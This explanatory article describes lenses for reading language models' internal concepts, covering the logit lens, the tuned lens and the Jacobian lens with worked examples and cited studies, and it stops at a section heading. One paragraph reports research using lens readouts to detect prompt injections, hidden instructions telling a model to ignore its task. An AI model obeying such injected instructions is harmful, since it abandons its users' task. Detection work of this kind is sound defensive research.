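# Reading a Language Model's Internal Concepts with the Logit Lens and the Jacobian Lens, and the Limits of Single-Token Concepts

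## How a language model stores information between its input and its output

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing what comes next. Between its input and its output, it works only with long lists of unlabeled numbers. A lens is a method for translating the model's internal state partway through the computation into a readout, a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Some of those words may appear in neither the input nor the output. The simplest lens, the logit lens, dates from 2020. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect that an internal state has on what the model later writes.

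All three lenses depend on a few facts about how a language model is built.

### Tokens and the vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and special characters. Its developers fix the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. Common words usually get one token each, while a rarer word such as "photoperiodism" may take several. This difference matters for any method that reads out one token at a time.

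Vocabularies have grown large. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 262,144 tokens for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, and 248,320 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B.

The model first looks up each input token in a table that holds one vector per vocabulary entry. Each vector is an ordered list of numbers, 2,560 in both of the models just named, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. At this stage, the vector for "webs" is the same in every sentence.

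### The residual stream

The model then keeps one vector, called the residual stream, at each token position and changes it layer by layer. Most later work follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, while the stream itself does no processing.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "webs" can take in something from "spins" and "animal" earlier in the sentence. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately; it transforms what is already there and often supplies facts that the model learned in training. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, and $a_{\ell}$ and $m_{\ell}$ are what the attention and MLP parts of that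 layer contribute, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell}.$$

Applied from the bottom of the model to the top, this says that the last vector is the original token vector plus everything that any layer has added:

$$h_{L} = h_{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_{k} + m_{k}).$$

Because the residual stream is a running sum, its vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so a tool made for the last layer can at least take a vector from the tenth as input. What one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase earlier information in this way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this additive structure lets researchers split a model's final prediction into contributions from its parts, and the logit lens builds on it.

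### From the last vector to the next token

After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a choice of token, in three operations.

The model first normalises the vector. The common method divides the vector by the typical size of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The result depends mainly on the vector's direction rather than its length.

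The model then uses the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to score every token in its vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, and each row is as long as the residual stream is wide. In Gemma 4 E4B, it has 262,144 rows of 2,560 numbers, or about 671 million numbers. The model scores a token by taking the inner product of that token's row and the normalised vector, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is large when the two vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. These scores are called logits, which is where the logit lens gets its name.

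The softmax function finally converts the scores $z_t$ into probabilities,

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, "8", "6" and "4", with scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It never changes the order of the tokens.

### Concepts as directions

The unembedding step treats each token as a direction in the vector space and measures how far the final vector points along it. Researchers have extended this idea to concepts in general and to vectors from any layer. On this view, a concept such as "spider", "past tense" or "this text is in French" corresponds to a direction $v$, and the inner product of $v$ with the residual stream measures how strongly the concept is present. In a two-dimensional example where $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), the residual-stream vector (3, 4)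 has an inner product of 5 with $v$, so the concept is strongly present. The vector (4, −3) has the same length, but its inner product with $v$ is 0.

Because the stream is a sum, one vector can carry many concepts at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to a bank of sliders that each input sets to different positions. Individual coordinates have no special status, so there is little point in interpreting them one by one. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

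A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 directions at right angles to one another, and a model plausibly has far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is that the concepts' directions are only nearly perpendicular, so a measurement along one also picks up a little of some others.

This account is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is a working hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Some models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle, and others represent the numbers they add as points on a spiral. Much evidence supports the weak form, for features including sentiment, grammatical number, latitude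 and longitude, and political leaning. For example, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model, and when they strengthened it, the model wrote more about the bridge.

Whether researchers find a direction for a concept can depend on how they define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. When the experimenters looked for directions that separate black pieces from white ones, they classified 62 to 75% of the pieces correctly. When they looked for directions that separate "my piece" from "your piece", they reached 99%, because the same vectors stored the information in those terms.

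Two further cautions apply directly to lenses. The mathematical arguments for why training should produce linear directions cover only the last layer, but in experiments the clearest directions tend to be in the middle of the model, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch. Directions can also change from one layer to the next, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes, so the direction for "spider" at layer 20 may differ from the one at layer 40. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

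### A concept the model needs and does not write

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continued with "8". To reach this answer by reasoning, the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. "Spider" is an intermediate concept, a step in this reasoning that the model never writes down. If the model represents "spider" at all, it does so in the residual stream, between the first layer and the last.

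The output alone cannot confirm this, since a model that had memorised the sentence would also write "8". Earlier work gives some reason to expect the two-step route. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated link is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether the indirect description increased the model's internal recall of the linking person, and whether greater recall helped the model use what it had learned about that person. For certain types of relation, the model followed the whole route in more than 80% of prompts. Averaged over all types, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second.

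*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found internal features for Texas. When they suppressed these and activated features for California in their place, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the one through Texas.

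The steps also don't always appear in the expected order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested models on questions with up to four links and recorded the earliest layer at which each link could be decoded. On four-link questions in Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the final answer became decodable at the end of the prompt in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity did at its own position. It is therefore too simple to describe a model as finishing one step before it starts the next, and a readout that shows "8" before "spider" would not prove that the model skipped the spider step.

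With those reservations, the prompt is an example of the problem lenses are meant to solve, which is to read a word like "spider" from the vectors in the middle layers when it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

### Contained, said and used

People who examine a model's internal vectors often mix up what information a vector contains, what the model will output next, and what information the model uses to produce that output. These can differ, and each needs its own kind of test.

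The standard test of what a vector contains is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the vector. If the probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from the vector, but the model itself may not have recovered it. For example, a powerful probe might output "spider" for the vector at the end of the prompt even if the vector holds only "animal" and "spins webs", because the probe can infer "spider" from those two. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and a control task in which experimenters assign the labels at random. If the probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about what the vector contains.

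The last layer determines what the model will say next, but the middle layers can hold information that the next token doesn't reveal. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the top entry in their lens's readout was "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers, the top entry changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

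Use is the hardest of the three to establish because it is a claim about cause and effect. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage in Spanish and found "Spanish" in the readouts whether the task was to name the language or to continue the passage. They then swapped the "Spanish" direction inside the model for the "French" one. After the swap, the model answered "French" when asked to name the language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it had used the "Spanish" direction only in the naming task.

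To show that a model uses the information in a vector, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they replaced "spider" with "ant" and the answer went from "8" to "6". A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Barez and colleagues warn that if removing a concept has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same answer.

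Such an intervention changes one vector to see how a later one changes, and for small changes the Jacobian describes this effect. The Jacobian of a function that turns one vector into another is the matrix of its first derivatives, with one entry for each pair of an output and an input. For example, the function that turns $(x, y)$ into $(x^2y,\; x+3y)$ has a Jacobian with rows $(2xy,\; x^2)$ and $(1,\; 3)$. At the point $(1, 2)$ these rows are $(4, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, so raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the first output by about 0.04 and the second by 0.01.

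In a language model, a Jacobian can relate the residual stream at a middle layer (the input) to the residual stream at the last layer (the output). If the stream is 2,560 numbers wide, this Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries. It describes the effects of small changes to the input well, but those of large changes only roughly, because the layers in between are not linear.

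## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to a residual-stream vector from an earlier layer. A blogger who writes under the name nostalgebraist tried this in 2020 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and described the result in the post *interpreting GPT*. In symbols:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

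The method needs no training and no data besides the prompt, and it gives one readout for each layer and position.

For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and three tokens. Let the rows of $W_U$ be (1, 0) for "8", (0, 1) for "spider" and (−1, 0) for "web", and leave out the normalisation, which would not change the order here. If the vector in a middle layer is (1, 3), the scores are 1, 3 and −1, and the readout is "spider". If the later layers then add (4, −2), the final vector is (5, 1), the scores are 5, 1 and −5, and the model writes "8".

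The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Nostalgebraist ran it on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3 and looked at the top token in every second layer. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave guesses of roughly the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and then better guesses. After "GPT-3, an aut", the readout went from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it went from "million" to a comma, when the actual next word was "billion". By the middle of the network, the model's eventual choice usually ranked high, even where it was not yet first.

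The input token almost never appeared at the top of a readout, even in the early layers. Nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the later ones to shift gradually toward the output. The model still retained the token, though. In a text where the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers. The model must have carried the word forward in some form that the readouts at that position did not show. Nostalgebraist therefore warns that the lens shows only part of what is going on.

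### Why it works, and what it assumes

The middle layers need not give readable words. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, as long as the later layers accounted for the rotation. In the example above, a quarter turn takes (1, 3) to (−3, 1). The scores become −3 for "8", 1 for "spider" and 3 for "web", so the lens would give "web" even though the vector holds the same information.

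Two facts about these models make such rotations unlikely. First, each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so a layer that contributes little barely changes it. Second, training uses weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the model's weights. One change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total, so training favours many small changes over one large one. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) also argues that the model has to express its results in the output coordinates by the last layer, which is easiest if it organises concepts in those coordinates throughout.

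These are reasons to expect that the logit lens will often work, but they don't prove that it will. The lens assumes that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes as its central assumption. This shared-coordinates assumption is true by definition at the last layer and plausible just before it. Whether it holds in earlier layers is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

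The running sum from the previous section gives another way to see what the lens leaves out. The model's actual scores are

$$W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)\Big),$$

where the sum collects everything that the later layers add. The logit lens sets that sum to zero. This does little harm if the later contributions are small, and more if they are large and push in the same direction on every input.

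### The logit lens as a truncated Taylor series

*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) derives the logit lens from Taylor expansions. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen base point by adding its value there, a term for its slope, and terms for higher derivatives. For example, if we estimate the square root of 5 from the base point 4, the value alone gives 2, and adding the slope term gives 2.25. The true figure is about 2.236. A jet of order $k$ is such an expansion cut off after the $k$-th derivative.

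Let $D(x) = W_U\,\text{norm}(x)$ be the operation that turns a vector into scores. The model computes $D(h_L)$ from the last vector. Expanding $D$ around the vector at an earlier layer gives

$$D(h_L) = D(h_\ell) + D'(h_\ell)\,(h_L - h_\ell) + \dots$$

where $D'$ is the Jacobian of $D$. If everything after the first term is dropped, what remains is $D(h_\ell)$, which is the logit lens before the softmax. The logit lens is therefore the jet of order zero, the roughest member of a whole family of approximations. The difference $h_L - h_\ell$ in the next term is exactly the sum of later contributions that the logit lens ignores.

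Chen and colleagues also tested the higher-order lenses, which gave more meaningful readouts on GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model on which the logit lens does poorly. Averaged over 100 sentences, the order-one scores were also closer to the model's output than the logit lens scores were. This is partly because the order-one term contains the final vector $h_L$ itself. If $D$ were exactly linear, the order-one lens would reproduce the model's output from any layer, and so reveal nothing about the layer it started from. The derivation is more useful for explaining what the logit lens omits than as evidence that its readouts mean something.

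### What researchers found with it

The evidence that they do mean something comes mostly from use. Any vector that a layer adds to the residual stream can be multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, did this with the building blocks of the MLP. They wrote each MLP's output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

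$$m = \sum_i c_i v_i,$$

where the model learns the vectors $v_i$ in training and the current input determines the weights $c_i$. The small, 12-layer GPT-2 has about 36,000 of these vectors. The researchers sampled 120 of them, and graduate students looked for patterns among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each. They could match 37% of these tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One vector, for instance, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top.

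When Geva and colleagues increased the weights of 10 of these vectors, GPT-2 produced almost 50% less toxic text. But the complete MLP outputs were much harder to read than the individual vectors. Excluding punctuation and common function words, annotators could match only 11.8% of the outputs' top tokens to a concept. A sum of readable vectors can therefore be hard to read, and the residual stream, which the logit lens decodes, is an even larger sum.

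Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to all of a model's weight matrices, including those for attention. Projecting an attention matrix gives a table of interactions between pairs of vocabulary items, which researchers can inspect without running the model. When Dar and colleagues trained GPT-2 further to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights, they obtained words that express opinions about films. They also used the vocabulary to transfer a sentiment classifier's weights between two separately trained models. In 30% of cases, the resulting model classified film reviews with 70% accuracy without further training.

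The best-known result comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), who studied Llama 2, an open model family from Meta whose training text was about 90% English. They showed the model four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur" ("flower"), and applied the logit lens at the position where the translation should begin. They used only Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could read both words' probabilities directly from the lens.

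Neither the Chinese word "花" nor its English equivalent, "flower", had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. "Flower" rose sharply around the middle, and "花" overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, English dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70 of 80. The same pattern appeared when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation.

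Wendler and colleagues favour the view that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts that belong to no particular language, rather than working in English and translating at the end. On their account, these concepts lie closer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. They measured how much of each vector lay along the token directions and found that the share was low throughout the English phase, rising only when the Chinese word took over. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it expresses every vector in tokens. A component nearly at right angles to the token directions hardly affects its readout, even if later layers depend on that component.

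If the English words reflect the training data, a model with a different mix of languages should give different readouts. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Aya-23-8B, which Cohere trained on a more balanced set of 23 languages. When the model translated from English into Chinese, several languages became active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Across 54 translation tasks, Aya-23's readouts differed significantly from those of the mostly English-trained Llama 3.1 in 8 of the 13 languages tested. In a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers. The more balanced training weakened English's dominance in Aya-23, but English was still the strongest language.

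The logit lens can also find intermediate concepts like "spider". In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 questions such as "What is the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia?", where the unstated middle entity is association football and the answer is England. Averaged over many questions, the middle entity's probability peaked in an earlier layer than the answer's. When the model could answer both halves of a question but not the whole, the middle entity often failed to appear, or appeared too weakly or too late.

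To test whether the model used the middle entity, Li and colleagues removed it by changing the vector at one layer so that the logit-lens scores of the entity's tokens fell to the minimum. They kept the other scores as close as possible to their original values, but could not match them all exactly because the vector has only 4,096 numbers and there are 32,000 scores. Removing the entity in layers 15 to 20 lowered the probability of the correct answer, while removing random tokens had almost no effect. A second experiment didn't rely on the lens. They took the attention outputs from a run on the second half of a question alone and inserted them, one at a time, into a run on the whole question. The insertions that raised the correct answer's score most were at layers 18 and 19, within the range found in the first experiment.

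This is the strongest of these early findings because it combines a readout with an intervention. However, it is still an average, and the later work on four-link questions described in the previous section shows that the order of the steps can be reversed. For names of several tokens, Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens, since the first token alone would confuse "United Kingdom" with "United States".

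### The tuned lens

Most of this work used GPT-2 and Llama models, on which the logit lens performs fairly well. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that it does much worse on other models. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. On a sample text, the lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21.

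They also found a systematic bias, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the vocabulary, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log_2 \frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

which is zero if the two are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $p$ favours. Belrose and colleagues compared how much probability the lens gave each token, averaged over a large body of text, with how much the model's final layer gave it. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from Pythia, a family of open research models, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

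The tuned lens corrects the logit lens in two steps. Where the logit lens sets the later layers' contributions to zero, the tuned lens adds a learned constant vector $b_\ell$, which can stand in for their average. It also multiplies the residual-stream vector by a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which can translate from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues added the matrix because the statistics of the residual stream drift apart as layers get further from each other. Together the two steps make an affine map, one for each layer:

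$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so as to minimise the average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)$$

over ordinary text, where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own final distribution. No human labels are involved. Because the target is what the model predicts and not the correct next word, the lens has less incentive to learn things that the model doesn't know.

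Training starts from the identity map, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens, and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. Each map is much smaller than a separate unembedding matrix for its layer would be. For a model like Gemma 4 E4B, $A_\ell$ would be about a hundredth of the size.

Belrose and colleagues judged the result mainly by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a prediction is about the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the lens is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. At every depth of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It was also much less biased. A tuned lens fitted to Meta's LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well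 on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further, as one fitted to Vicuna itself.

A lens could predict the output well and still rely on parts of the vector that the model ignores. To check for this, the researchers developed causal basis extraction, which works as follows:

1. Find the direction whose removal changes the tuned lens's output the most, where removal means setting the vector's component along that direction to its average value.
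2. Find the most influential direction at right angles to the first, then the most influential one at right angles to both, and so on.
3. Remove each of these directions from the model's own residual stream and measure how much the model's final output changes.

In layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Every direction that was important to the lens was also important to the model, but some directions with almost no influence on the lens still had a small influence on the model.

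This is good evidence that the tuned lens and the model respond to the same parts of the vector, but it doesn't show that the lens translates those parts into the right words. The extracted directions have no words attached, so a direction that matters because it represents "spider" would pass the test even if the lens translated it as "8".

An affine map also cannot reproduce what an MLP does, however much it is trained, because the MLP is not linear. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) used the tuned lens to score attention heads, the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention part, by how much each contributes to the answer. A head gets a low score under both the logit lens and the tuned lens if its output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it.

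### Linear shortcuts and the future lens

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used similar linear maps to estimate the last layer's vector from an earlier layer's. These maps predicted the model's output more accurately than applying the unembedding matrix directly to the earlier vector. The results also suggested that GPT-2 and BERT, an earlier Google model, often reach their final output in early layers. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) made the maps smaller by passing each vector through a bottleneck 1% as wide as the residual stream. Its training minimises the squared distance to the later vector and doesn't use the output distribution.

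All these methods concern the next token. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single vector also holds information about later tokens. The study used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, and applied both linear approximations and interventions that insert a vector into another context. At some layers, one vector was enough to predict the model's subsequent tokens with more than 48% accuracy. A middle-layer vector can therefore hold a good deal of information about later text that a next-token readout is not designed to show.

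### Predicting the answer and showing the steps

The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does, but its training loss gives a strong reason to doubt that it is better for reading intermediate concepts. Suppose the model is certain that the next token is "8". The loss, a KL divergence, then reduces to $-\log_2 q(\text{"8"})$, where $q$ is the probability that the lens gives to "8". A readout with 80% on "spider" and 10% on "8" has a loss of about 3.3 bits, while one with 90% on "8" has a loss of about 0.15 bits. Training therefore penalizes the lens for reading out "spider", even if that is what the vector represents.

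This problem can occur in the three-token model, where the later layers add (4, −2) to the middle vector (1, 3). If they add about the same vector on most inputs, training can set $A_\ell$ to the identity and $b_\ell$ to (4, −2). The tuned lens then turns (1, 3) into (5, 1), which matches the model's output exactly. Its top token for the middle layer is therefore "8", where the logit lens would give "spider".

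In real models, the tuned lens's map has to work for all kinds of text, so it can predict the final output early only where the middle layers make that output predictable. Wendler and colleagues anticipated this problem and so chose the logit lens. The final output in their experiments was Chinese, so a lens trained to match it would learn to turn English-like vectors into Chinese words and, in their words, "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

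Gurnee and colleagues later observed the effect directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a question with "Mars" as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but at lower ranks. Their explanation is that the lens can predict early what kind of token is coming and then outputs the most likely token of that kind in every layer. The tuned lens also recovered known intermediate concepts less often than the logit lens did in systematic tests.

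They also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the learned matrix was practically the identity, and without the constant $b_\ell$ the tuned lens and the logit lens gave nearly the same readouts. The gain in prediction at those depths therefore came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, a vector that is the same for every prompt. Adding it is reasonable if the goal is to estimate the output, but it provides no information about how the model processes a particular prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* criticizes the tuned lens more generally for having a correlational objective rather than a causal one.

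Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens for a different purpose. They regard each layer as revising the model's prediction of the next token, and they wanted to read that prediction after each revision. Correcting for bias matters for this purpose because, if a lens always underrates certain tokens in the early layers, their later rise is caused by the lens and doesn't show that the model has processed new evidence. The tuned lens succeeds at this task, and Gurnee and colleagues confirm that it predicts the model's output better at every depth than the logit lens or their own Jacobian lens.

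Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of guesses to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that tell a model to ignore its task. On 5 of 9 tasks, the tuned lens's readouts separated manipulated prompts from normal ones perfectly or almost perfectly, and the logit lens did worse on most tasks. But a simpler method that uses only the vectors from one middle layer did at least as well as the tuned lens on nearly all the tasks. The tuned lens had a clearer advantage in measuring how difficult an example is. The layer at which its top guess stops changing gives some indication of how late in training the model learned the example, and the tuned lens tracked this better than the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks.

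The tuned lens does not always report the model's final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models classification tasks in which the worked examples had wrong labels. The accuracy of the tuned-lens readouts peaked in an early layer and fell to chance by the last one, so the early readouts were more accurate than the model's final answers. The lens is fitted to ordinary text, so it cannot predict a reversal that happens only on unusual prompts. Its tendency to show the final answer early is strongest when the later layers process the text in a routine way.

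The tuned lens is therefore better for finding out what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The logit lens is safer for checking whether "spider" is among the concepts in the vector, because it has no training that could bias it toward the final answer, "8", but it is reliable only where the layers share coordinates. Correcting for changing coordinates without introducing this bias requires a method that isn't fitted to the model's predictions.

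## The Jacobian lens, its definition and its computation

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for changes in coordinates between layers using the model's own derivatives rather than a training target. These derivatives describe how a small change to a middle-layer vector affects the vectors at the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues average them over many texts and use the result to translate a middle layer's coordinates into the output's.

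### Definition

Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last layer's vector at position $t$. Through attention, it also shifts the last layer's vectors at later positions, but not at earlier ones, because attention moves information only forward through the text. To a first approximation, the shift at position $t'$ is

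$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta,$$

where the fraction stands for a Jacobian matrix. A prompt has one such matrix for every pair of positions. The J-lens uses their average,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

taken over a collection of prompts, all positions $t$ in each prompt, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. This gives one square matrix per layer, which then stays the same for every input.

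To read a vector, one multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's own final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

The matrix replaces all the layers after $\ell$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$, which is the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* confirmed this numerically with an independent implementation and found no difference between the two lenses' scores.

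The running sum in the residual stream explains how the two lenses are related. For the effect of a position on itself,

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k).$$

The logit lens keeps only the identity term $I$, while the J-lens also includes the average first-order effect of the later layers. The two lenses nearly agree close to the output, where few layers remain, and the correction is larger in earlier layers. The effect on a later position has no $I$ term, because one position can influence another only through attention.

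The matrix $J_\ell$ has the same place in the lens formula as the tuned lens's learned matrix $A_\ell$, but the J-lens has no constant vector like $b_\ell$, which accounts for nearly all of the tuned lens's early gains in prediction. The J-lens cannot improve its predictions this way because everything in its readout depends on the vector it is reading.

Without the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of $h_\ell$ with that token's row of $W_U J_\ell$, so a researcher interested only in "spider" can compute a single inner product. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens's token directions, which Gurnee and colleagues call J-lens vectors. They use the name J-space for the set of all vectors that are combinations of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights.

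*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the exact score with the normalisation included. If $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $w$, $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of learned factors in the final normalisation, and $r$ is the typical size by which it divides, the score is

$$\frac{u_w \cdot (\Gamma J_\ell h_\ell)}{r}.$$

The divisor is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. An exact token direction has to include the factors in $\Gamma$ because they can affect the ranking.

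The normalisation also makes the lens differ slightly from an average effect on the scores. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that the derivative of the normalisation depends on the context. When the final vector is long, a given shift in it changes the scores less, because the normalisation divides by a larger number. The J-lens averages the shifts in the final vector before any normalisation, so it doesn't account for this difference between contexts.

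### A worked example

Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and two tokens, and ignore the normalisation. The output directions are (1, 0) for "legs" and (0, 1) for "spider", and the vector at a middle layer is $h = (2, 1)$. The logit lens gives "legs" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 1, so it ranks "legs" first.

Two prompts have the Jacobians

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{with mean}\quad J = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

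In both prompts, raising the first coordinate of $h$ by a small amount raises the score of "spider" by the same amount. Raising the second coordinate by a small amount raises the score of "legs" by twice that amount in the first prompt and has no effect in the second.

Multiplying $h$ by the mean gives $Jh = (1, 2)$, so the Jacobian lens gives "legs" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 2. The token directions at this layer are the rows of $W_U J$, which are (0, 1) for "legs" and (1, 0) for "spider". The middle layer thus stores "spider" in the coordinate that the output uses for "legs", so the logit lens misreads the vector, an error that the Jacobian lens corrects.

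The first prompt's Jacobian alone would give (2, 2), a tie, because the second coordinate has an unusually strong effect in that prompt. Averaging halves this effect, because the other prompt lacks it, and leaves the effect on "spider" unchanged. Averaging over 1,000 prompts would reduce an effect that occurs in only one of them to a thousandth of its size.

### Why the average is taken over many contexts

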